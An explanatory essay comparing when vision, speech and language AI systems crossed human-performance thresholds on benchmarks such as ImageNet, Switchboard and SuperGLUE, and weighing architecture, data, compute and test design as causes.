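# Why AI progress is uneven across vision, speech and language, and whether the causes can forecast the next jumps

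## What would count as an explanation of uneven progress?

Artificial intelligence has advanced at very different speeds on different kinds of task. In the early 2010s neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, began to break records at naming the objects in photographs and turning speech into text. *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015), a review in *Nature*, listed those records but reported only "extremely promising results" for language. Five years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described language models that could write coherent passages several paragraphs long. Language models then overtook image and speech systems in the range of things they could do, and progress in robotics came later still.

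How hard people find a task is a poor guide to this order. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Yet leading models still misread simple pictures. One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company get it wrong.

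If we knew why vision and speech advanced first, and why language then pulled ahead, we could look for the same cause in other areas and perhaps predict the next jump. There are four competing explanations: the design of the networks, the supply of data, the computing power laboratories used, and the tests, which may make the order look clearer than it was.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. LeCun and colleagues describe a system that sorts photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. It takes in the brightness values of the pixels and produces a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the network's answer.

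At first the scores are useless because the network's weights have not been tuned. These are adjustable numbers, which LeCun and colleagues compare to knobs, that determine what the network does with a picture. To tune them, researchers collect many pictures and label each with the right category. The training program runs a few pictures through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the scores are from the right answers. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate whether a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This step is called backpropagation. The program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next few pictures until the loss stops falling. This repeated adjustment is called gradient descent. Researchers then test the network on pictures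 that were not used in training. A benchmark is a test of this kind that many groups share, with fixed items and a fixed scoring rule.

This is labelled training, and its bottleneck is that somebody has to supply the labels. Self-supervised learning removes that need by taking the answers from the data. Engineers hide the next word of a sentence, have the network predict it, and compute the loss by comparing the prediction with the real word. Any text will do, and it needs no annotation. For pictures, they add random noise to a photograph and train the network to predict the noise, which they know because they added it. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild stresses in *The New Associationism* (2026) how little else changes. Gradient descent runs the same way whatever the source of the answer. Most of today's large models begin with a long stage of self-supervised learning on broad data, called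 pretraining, before their developers adapt them to particular uses.

### Modalities and tokens

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as images, speech, text, video or robot movement. A computer stores all of these as arrays of numbers, but the arrays have different shapes. LeCun and colleagues sort them by number of dimensions, with one for text, two for images and sound spectrograms, and three for video.

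The shape matters because a network's architecture, or layout, can take advantage of it. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern found in one place can appear in any other. Researchers call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. These suit photographs very well, but it is less clear whether they suit a paragraph, where a pronoun may refer to a name forty words back.

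Most current models take a more uniform approach and cut everything into tokens, the units that a model reads or predicts. A text token is a word or a piece of one. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) turned pictures into tokens in two ways. The first used three tokens per pixel, for its red, green and blue values, so a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail became 3,072 tokens. The second used a separate network to compress a 64-by-64-pixel picture into as few as 256 tokens, and sixteen frames of video into 4,096. They then trained one architecture, the transformer, to predict the next token in images, video, mathematics problems and mixtures of text and pictures, with only minor adjustments for each.

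### Compute and the scaling law

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For transformers, Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens processed in training. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights and their largest dataset had about 23 billion tokens, so training that model on one pass through the dataset would take about 2 × 10^20 operations. They report compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the pass would take about 2.4 petaflop-days.

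A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its compute. For compute, Henighan and colleagues found that one form fitted every modality for which they trained models:

L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^a

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because the data are partly unpredictable. In a photograph, for example, the earlier pixels don't determine the exact shade of the next one. The other term is the part that compute can remove. C₀ is the amount of compute at which that term equals 1, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

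For the 32-by-32 thumbnails, the fitted values are E = 2.21, C₀ = 3.6 × 10^-9 petaflop-days and a = 0.1. With one petaflop-day of compute, the removable part of the loss is 0.143 and the total is about 2.35. Raising compute to a thousand petaflop-days halves the removable part to 0.072 and lowers the total to 2.28. These losses are in nats, a logarithmic measure of surprise. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible shades would give a loss of 5.55 nats, while a loss of 2.35 corresponds to giving the correct shade a probability of roughly one in ten.

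So a thousandfold increase in compute changed only the second digit of the loss. Henighan and colleagues have evidence that the extra compute was not wasted. When they retrained their picture models to name objects, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. A small drop in loss can therefore come with a substantial gain in ability. The formula can't be used to work out how large that gain will be, or on which tasks, and this matters for anyone using it to forecast.

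The exponents for language and for the thumbnails also can't be compared directly, because they describe different quantities. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate E for language, even with data from the largest models of the time, so the language exponent of 0.048 describes the whole loss, while the thumbnail exponent of 0.1 describes only the removable part. The language exponent is about half the size, but that doesn't show that language responds less to compute.

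Researchers still use the constant term to study where scale stops helping. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), for instance, fits a similar floor to the error rates of five model series on questions about images, using model size and the number of image tokens in place of compute. The floor was an error rate of 20% or more in 20% of the fits for perception questions and 33% of those for reasoning questions. Such a floor is an extrapolation from one model series, and a new training method could lower it.

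### Three thresholds in one photograph

The question "When did machines learn to see?" has no answer until someone specifies a level of performance, called a capability threshold. Naming objects in photographs can illustrate three such thresholds.

Human parity on a benchmark means that the system's score equals that of a stated group of people on a stated test. For photographs, the usual test is ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into fixed categories. Reliable use means that the system gives the right answer nearly every time in the setting where it is used. A warehouse that runs the system on its own cameras, for example, will have bad light, odd angles and objects that fit none of the categories. General ability means that the system can, without further training, correctly answer a question about a photograph that nobody trained it to answer, such as the one about the mugs.

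Good scores can come years before dependable behaviour, and the gap is easy to measure even among today's best models. The top five models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%.

The choice of threshold can also reverse the order that needs explaining. Vision and speech systems led on early benchmarks, but language models led on general ability. An explanation of why "vision came first" may be right about ImageNet scores and irrelevant to anything broader, and people debating this subject often switch between the two without acknowledging it.

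### Four claims that could be false

According to the architecture explanation, researchers had a design that suited images, the convolutional network, before they had one that suited text. This explanation would be false if older text designs performed as well as later ones when given the same data and compute.

According to the data explanation, vision and speech came first because researchers had large labelled collections for them, and language advanced quickly once researchers could train networks on the text of the internet. This explanation would be weakened if networks had had access to plenty of text all along but could not learn from it. Rothschild argues that faster hardware and larger datasets would have achieved little if nobody had recognised that predicting the next token was a sufficient training task. That seems right, and it means that "the data existed" has to mean data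 in a form that some known training task could use. It also leaves open whether the invention of training tasks should be a separate item on the list.

The compute explanation is that progress followed spending on computing power. It has some support in speech, where LeCun and colleagues credit graphics chips with letting researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster, in time for record results in 2009. The explanation fails if language systems had comparable compute at the time but still lagged.

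The remaining claim is that the order of the fields depends partly on the tests used to measure them, so it should change when the tests do. Our World in Data's chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* shows how this could happen, because it sets human performance at 0 and the first AI score on each benchmark at -100. Suppose people score 90 on two tests and the current system scores 80 on both. If the first system scored 50 on one test and 10 on the other, the same ten-point shortfall appears as -25 for the first test and -12.5 for the second.

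The choice of comparison group also matters. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, argue that a model is uneven only by comparison with a human profile. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. But the mathematics average comes from experts, and the model would look even more uneven compared with the general public. The measurement claim would be false if the order stayed the same under every reasonable change of test, scale and comparison group.

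### Three standards of proof

An explanation must at least fit the known order in which vision, speech and language advanced. All four claims can do this with a little adjustment, because there is only one history to fit and the proposed causes, or drivers, rose together in it. Once networks did well on photographs, laboratories had reason to collect more photographs, buy more chips and refine the architecture, so a field that was ahead for one reason was soon ahead for several.

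The drivers also depend on one another within a single training run. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly with model size, data or compute only when the other two are not bottlenecks. By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. With less data, the extra size is partly wasted, so there is no single way to divide progress into a percentage from data and a percentage from size.

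An explanation meets a stronger standard if it survives an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Kaplan and colleagues did this cleanly for the shape of transformers, keeping the number of weights constant while varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. The loss changed by only a few percent. This suggests that fine details of layout don't matter much, but leaves open whether the transformer itself was decisive. Henighan and colleagues came close to holding architecture fixed across modalities, but they did not equalise the data, and they took their language results from GPT-3, a far larger model than any they trained on pictures.

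Even careful comparisons of finished commercial models can't explain why progress is uneven. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about the relative positions of objects, against 87.2% for people, who saw a different subset of the questions. But such models differ from their predecessors in size, data and training method all at once, and *FlowBench* states that its evaluation cannot identify which of these was responsible for the result.

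Experiments show what a factor can do under today's conditions, but not necessarily what held language back in 2012. The most demanding standard is therefore that the explanation would have predicted a later shift using only what people knew at the time. Checking this against past events is called a backtest. It is weaker than a real forecast because whoever picks the rule already knows how things turned out.

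Existing forecasts vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. LeCun and colleagues expected deep learning to have "many more successes in the near future" because it could take advantage of growing compute and data. They were right, but almost any success would have confirmed their forecast. Kaplan and colleagues were more specific. They predicted that larger language models would keep improving, and gave a formula for the loss. But the formula does not show at what point a model starts to write working programs or count mugs. To forecast a shift in capability, a forecaster would have to record the modality, the threshold and either a date or an amount of compute before the result was known.

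## When did vision, speech and language cross their thresholds?

Dating a past advance, like forecasting one, requires specifying a modality, a threshold and a test. The table lists the main crossings for images, speech and text, plus two cases in which the system fell short of people. Scores on ImageNet and the two speech tests, Switchboard and CallHome, are error rates, so lower is better. On the other tests, higher is better.

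| Modality | Threshold | Date | System | Score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Untrained people on ImageNet | 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% error | about 19% error |
| Images | Trained annotator on ImageNet | February 2015 | PReLU-nets (Microsoft) | 4.94% error | 5.1% error |
| Images | Reading analogue clocks | Not crossed by early 2026 | GPT-5.4 High (OpenAI) | 50.6% | about 90% |
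| Speech | Working transcribers on Switchboard | October 2016 | Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% error | 5.9% error |
| Speech | IBM's best transcriber on Switchboard | August 2017 | Microsoft's recogniser | 5.1% error | 5.1% error |
| Speech | IBM's best transcriber on CallHome | May 2021 | IBM's recogniser | 6.8% error | 6.8% error |
| Text | Exact answers on SQuAD | January 2018 | Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft | 82.4% and 82.7% | 82.3% |
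| Text | GLUE | Mid-2019 | XLNet (Carnegie Mellon and Google) | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| Text | SuperGLUE, after training on each task | January 2021 | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| Text | SuperGLUE, from 32 examples per task | 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 71.8 | 89.8 |

The table includes GPT-3 despite its low score because it did the tasks without any training on them, which makes it the table's earliest example of general ability.

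### Images

The ImageNet contest began in 2010 and gave every team the same data and the same test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers held back. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as right if any of them matched the label, because a photograph often shows several things but has only one label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs with no match.

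In the first two years of the ImageNet competition, the leading teams trained fairly simple classifiers on hand-designed descriptions of edges and textures. The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, trained on graphics processors. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures. The best rival that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. By 2014 almost every team was using convolutional networks.

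Russakovsky and colleagues also measured how well people do. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test with an error of 5.1%. Another practised on only 100 and labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. The 5.1% became the human score that later papers tried to beat, whether or not it was fair. The 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, still had a higher error of 6.7%.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% with six combined networks, 0.16 points below the annotator's. That lead was too small to be conclusive, since the human score came from a sample of 1,500 pictures and is uncertain by about a point either way. The lead became convincing in December, when the same Microsoft team's much deeper ResNet reached 3.57%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with being the first to beat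 the human score, although the 4.94% result came ten months earlier. Either result puts the crossing in 2015. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired this part of the contest.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, had five people try the ImageNet task without special training. They were right on 74% to 89% of the pictures. The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes their median score, 81%, as the untrained level. By that measure, machines took more than 14 years to reach the untrained level, in 2012, and only three more to pass the trained annotator.

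Both figures are uncertain. The 14-year figure counts from LeNet, a 1998 convolutional network, but AI Impacts doesn't know when the first successful image classifier appeared. The three-year figure depends on using the median of five people whose scores varied. The 2011 winner, with 74.2% right, already matched the weakest of them, while AlexNet was still behind the strongest, whom no contest entry beat until 2014. It would be just as reasonable to say that machines took about three years to pass through the range of untrained people, and then passed the trained annotator within months.

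AlexNet, often described as a sudden break with the past, arrived about three years ahead of the earlier trend, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Between 2010 and 2011 the best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the old pace. Cutting a point from a large error rate is easier than cutting one from a small error rate, so AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and with its reciprocal, which gave four years and six years. All three estimates are below the ten-year jump that AI Impacts was looking for.

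AI Impacts acknowledges that the earlier trend consists of only two data points, which weakens this result. If the trend line instead runs from the 2010 winner to AlexNet's best rival in 2012, the old methods were improving by only one percentage point a year, and AlexNet's 9.8-point lead equals almost ten years of progress at that rate. That line uses data from 2012, so it isn't a proper forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on a single data point.

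The 2011 ImageNet winner cut the previous year's error by 9%, and AlexNet cut it by 36% in 2012. Later winners cut it by a further 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015. Progress therefore sped up in 2012 and stayed fast for years, with larger proportional gains in 2014 and 2015 than AlexNet's.

Machine vision remained unreliable despite good contest scores. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Their networks made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but they missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 13% of GoogLeNet's errors were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter, which rarely misled the human annotator.

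Results in 2026 are still mixed. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time. Driving is probably the clearest case of reliable use. Waymo's driverless cars reached about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025. But driverless services mostly operate where the weather is good, and people can take over remotely.

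### Speech

The speech recognisers of the 2000s combined several components. An acoustic model estimated which piece of a speech sound each short slice of audio contained. A hidden Markov model, which describes sequences statistically, allowed for variation in how long people held each sound. A language model then favoured strings of words that were likely in English.

From 2009, researchers began to get better results by using a deep neural network in the acoustic model and keeping the rest of the speech recognition system. They started with TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, and moved on to everyday speech. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) pooled results from groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. In two of the comparisons, the old and new acoustic models were trained on the same 309 hours of speech.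 The error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1% on Switchboard, a set of phone conversations between strangers, and from 27.4% to 18.5% on another set of calls. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) first reported the second result.

These percentages are word error rates. To compute one, a scoring program lines up the recogniser's transcript with a correct transcript and counts three kinds of mistake: substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

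word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says the ten words "well it was a long time and I liked it", and the recogniser produces "well it is a long a time and I liked". It has replaced "was" with "is", inserted an "a" and dropped the final "it", which makes three errors in ten words, or a word error rate of 30%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) lists all three among the most frequent errors of IBM's recogniser. The measure gives every word equal weight, so a missing "it" counts as much as a wrong name. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can go above 100%.

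Speech had no single moment like AlexNet. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000, then stalled at around 15% in the mid-2000s. The neural network's 16.1% was therefore close to what the best existing systems already achieved, but it was impressive because the network needed less training speech and fewer passes over each recording. An older-style recogniser with 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes still had an error of 17.1%. Laboratories then refined the networks and set new records, and by 2015 IBM had reduced the error to 8.0%.

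In 2012, the new neural speech recognisers were useful for some purposes but far too inaccurate for others. On live recordings from Google's voice input service, the neural version had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 16.0% for an older system that Google had trained on far more speech. On YouTube videos, it got 47.6% of the words wrong, only slightly better than the previous system's 52.3%.

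Microsoft announced human parity on Switchboard in October 2016. To get a human score for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without telling the transcribers. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, where the callers are friends and relatives and talk more casually. In the revised version of the paper, Microsoft's system scored 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so the system made roughly 20 fewer errors there than the transcribers.

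Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the existing figures for human error, so they took new measurements. Three transcribers listened to each recording several times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's recogniser had rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, which meant about 90 more word errors than the best transcriber on Switchboard and about 750 more on CallHome. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

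Microsoft matched the 5.1% five months later, as Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. Parity on CallHome came in 2021, when Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury combined four networks in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* and reached 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. The date of human parity in speech is 2016, 2017 or 2021, depending on how carefully the human transcribers worked and who was talking. The 4.3% was still the best published Switchboard result a year later, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). By then researchers were turning to recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which can transcribe many kinds of recording without being adjusted for each.

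### Language

Neural networks reached everyday language products some years later. In September 2016, Google described a neural system for Google Translate. Human raters compared translations of simple, isolated sentences side by side and found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's output than in the older phrase-based system's, but they still rated human translations higher.

The next landmark was reading comprehension. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, a system gets a Wikipedia passage and a question, and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score for exact answers. That October, Google's BERT also beat the human score on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, by 93.2 to 91.2. The test measures a narrow skill, because the answer is always in the passage.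 A later version added questions that the passage does not answer.

BERT was also important because Google pretrained it once on a large body of text, and engineers could then adapt the same network to many tasks with a little extra training on each. GLUE, a benchmark released in 2018, suited this approach well. Our World in Data explains that it combines several kinds of task, including judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. XLNet, a relative of BERT, scored above the human average on GLUE by mid-2019.

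Researchers had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score in October 2019, about five months after the benchmark appeared. No system passed the human score until around the start of 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 against 89.8 for people. *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), on Contextual AI's blog, says that GLUE was saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster, which is right for SuperGLUE only if "saturated" means close to the human score.

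All of these systems needed extra training for each task, but GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, did not. It had 175 billion weights and had learned only to predict the next token of text. To give it a task, the user typed a description and a few worked examples, followed by the new case, and the weights didn't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and a test with a handful of examples is a few-shot test. When given several sums with their answers and then a sum without one, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 10% of five-digit ones.

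On SuperGLUE, with 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8, far below people and the best fine-tuned systems, though slightly above a fine-tuned BERT. Judged by human parity, it was a step backwards. But without retraining, GPT-3 could also translate, answer trivia questions and write short news articles that people could barely tell from real ones. They guessed right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AlexNet could only choose among its 1,000 categories, and its makers would have had to retrain it to add another.

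GPT-3's successors have gone well beyond this. Stanford HAI reports that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching gold-medal level while working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. Google's 2024 score was 28, at silver-medal level.

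Reliability has come more slowly here too. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the success rate rose from about 12% to 66.3%, compared with 72% for people, so models still fail about one attempt in three. Stanford HAI reports that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of professional work such as tax and mortgage processing, and few clients would accept that error rate from a tax adviser.

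### Producing speech, pictures and video

The dates for generating images and speech are less firm than those for recognising them, because generation had no contest like ImageNet with a fixed human score. Speech generation came early. In December 2017, listeners rated speech from Google's text-to-speech system Tacotron 2 at 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for professional recordings. That is close to parity on the narrow task of reading a sentence aloud.

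Making a picture of whatever a user describes is a much broader task, and it came later. OpenAI showed its first DALL·E model, which draws from written captions, in January 2021. Video followed, and Stanford HAI describes tests on more than 18,000 videos generated by Google DeepMind's Veo 3, in which the model could show objects floating in water and find routes through mazes without being trained on those tasks. GPT-3 did something similar with text five years earlier. The evidence for Veo 3 is weaker, though, because Stanford HAI gives no human score and says only that video models are "starting to" capture how objects behave.

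### The lead changes hands

The familiar order of images, then speech, then language is correct if each is dated by when it first matched some human score. But by a stricter standard, matching the best human transcriber in IBM's CallHome tests, speech reached parity four months after DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE. The head start of images and speech is easier to establish, because neural networks transformed both between 2009 and 2012 but did not do the same for translation until 2016 or for reading tests until 2018.

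Language then caught up quickly. Machines needed more than two decades to match people on Switchboard, which dates from the 1990s, but five years on ImageNet, a little over one on GLUE and less than two on SuperGLUE. The intervals shortened partly because GLUE and SuperGLUE came out when language models were already improving fast. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the intervals don't directly measure how quickly each field was progressing.

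The order is reversed for general ability. Language models had it in a limited form in 2020, with GPT-3. Image models followed in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP, which can sort pictures into categories a user describes in words. Whisper brought something similar to speech recognition in 2022, and video models showed the first signs of it in 2025. Robots are further behind, and Stanford HAI puts their success rate on real household tasks at 12%.

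An explanation has to account for why images and speech led early and why they lost that lead within about eight years. Anything that made pictures easier to learn from, such as a well-suited network design, can explain the lead but not its loss. A permanent advantage for text can't explain the early lead, because language should then have been ahead in 2012. Either the balance between the causes shifted during those years, or narrow recognition and general ability depend on different things.

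## How much of the order is created by the tests?

Microsoft's network beat the trained ImageNet annotator in February 2015 by 0.16 percentage points. Slightly harder photographs or a better annotator would have changed the date, just as IBM's more careful transcribers delayed human parity on CallHome by more than four years. A scoring rule can also make steady progress look like a jump, and a field with few tests has few chances to set records. Some of the order of vision, speech and language may therefore come from the tests, and architecture, data and compute don't need to explain that part.

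### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test to see whether image classifiers would score as well on new pictures. The new photographs came from Flickr, like the originals, and were uploaded in about the same period. Paid workers checked them under the original instructions, and the researchers selected 10,000 for the new test. They then ran classifiers from a span of ten years on both tests, counting only each classifier's first guess.

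Every system did worse on the new pictures. The best one fell from 83% to 72%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and an older method without a neural network from 35.1% to 24.1%. On the more lenient top-5 measure, the best system of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%. That drop is about equal to the previous five years of progress, since the winner of the 2013 contest had scored 89% on the original test.

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new pictures were a little harder. Researchers had tuned their networks against the old pictures for years and might have overfitted them to the quirks of those pictures, but that should have hurt the newest systems most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidate pictures,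 the scores returned almost to their original level.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five trained people labelled pictures from the old and new sets with equal accuracy, while every model scored lower on the new one. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best labeller. ImageNet also includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, which favours machines over most people. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still about 4 points ahead of the best model on the old pictures and about 10 points ahead on the new ones.

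*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) made bigger changes. Volunteers and paid workers placed household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds in their own homes, then photographed them. Classifiers scored 40% to 45% lower than on ImageNet.

By Shankar and colleagues' standard, human parity on photographs came in about 2020, not 2015. DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE at roughly the same time, so vision's lead on this threshold nearly disappears. But Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that language systems often reached above-human scores by exploiting accidental patterns in a test, which did not carry over to other data. Rebuilding SuperGLUE might well move its parity date later too.

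AlexNet's lead over the older method held up much better, shrinking only from 21 points on the original pictures to 20 on the new ones. The size of that lead is uncertain because Recht and colleagues had to write their own version of the older method, which did worse than the published one.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Language models seemed to acquire some skills suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose sharply from that size. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models.

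In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
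|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 is a large improvement, but the model still fails the 20-token test almost nine times in ten. The much smaller step from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles its score on that test. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

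Schaeffer and colleagues supported this in three ways. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, performance rose smoothly with model size. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives no credit for a near miss. They also produced sudden jumps in the scores of image networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every picture in a group correctly.

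The reply explains how a smooth rise in p can look like a jump, but not why p rises or how large a model must be to reach 0.95. It also doesn't fully explain GPT-3's addition scores. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right, which implies an accuracy of about 93% per digit. At that accuracy it should have got roughly 70% of five-digit sums right, but it got only 10%. GPT-3 was less accurate per digit on longer sums, and compounding alone can't explain that.

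Strict scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A program with one wrong token in twenty may not run at all, so its user really does see a jump when the model stops making such errors. Changing the scoring rule also would not have let AlexNet answer questions about a photograph the way GPT-3 could answer questions about a text.

The scoring rule affected how early progress became visible in each field. ImageNet's top-5 rule and the word error rate both give credit for partly right answers. If speech recognisers had earned credit only for perfect 20-word sentences, the change of acoustic model that cut the Switchboard word error rate from 23.6% to 16.1% would have raised their score from about 0.5% to 3%, assuming that errors fall independently. Real errors cluster, so the true scores would be somewhat higher, but few people would have called the gain a breakthrough.

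Strict scoring would have lowered the human transcribers' score too, so it would not have changed the date of parity much. It also cannot account for the whole delay in language, because neural networks did not transform machine translation until 2016, even though human raters give credit for imperfect translations.

### Which tests exist, and when they stop being useful

Vision researchers had more tests than language researchers, and they had them earlier. Ott and colleagues found 2,447 benchmarks for vision and 1,318 for language in results collected from Papers With Code, a website that recorded benchmark scores. Progress on image classification was continuous from 2013, whereas most of the language tests appeared between 2015 and 2019.

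That gave vision more opportunities to show progress, but it doesn't fully explain why language came later. A few language benchmarks existed before 2015, and researchers reported only a small number of new records on them. The largest relative gains in language came in 2018 and 2019. But the website's coverage is incomplete, and it may have missed some earlier results.

Sudden rises were common across the two fields. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. In 460 the scores grew steadily, in 378 they soon levelled off, and in 241 they stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would have missed the jumps in that last group, which is more than a fifth of the total.

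Scores can also level off because the leading systems are close to the maximum, where a test can no longer measure further improvement. Ott and colleagues report that the 2021 AI Index noted that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening while language systems were outpacing the available tests. Part of vision's apparent slowdown may therefore have come from a shortage of harder tests.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how widespread this problem is among 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models score too close together to tell apart and are near the best score anyone has achieved. Their index uses the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models, s₁ and s₅, and the standard error (SE) of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance:

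S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The saturation index, S, approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to chance. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

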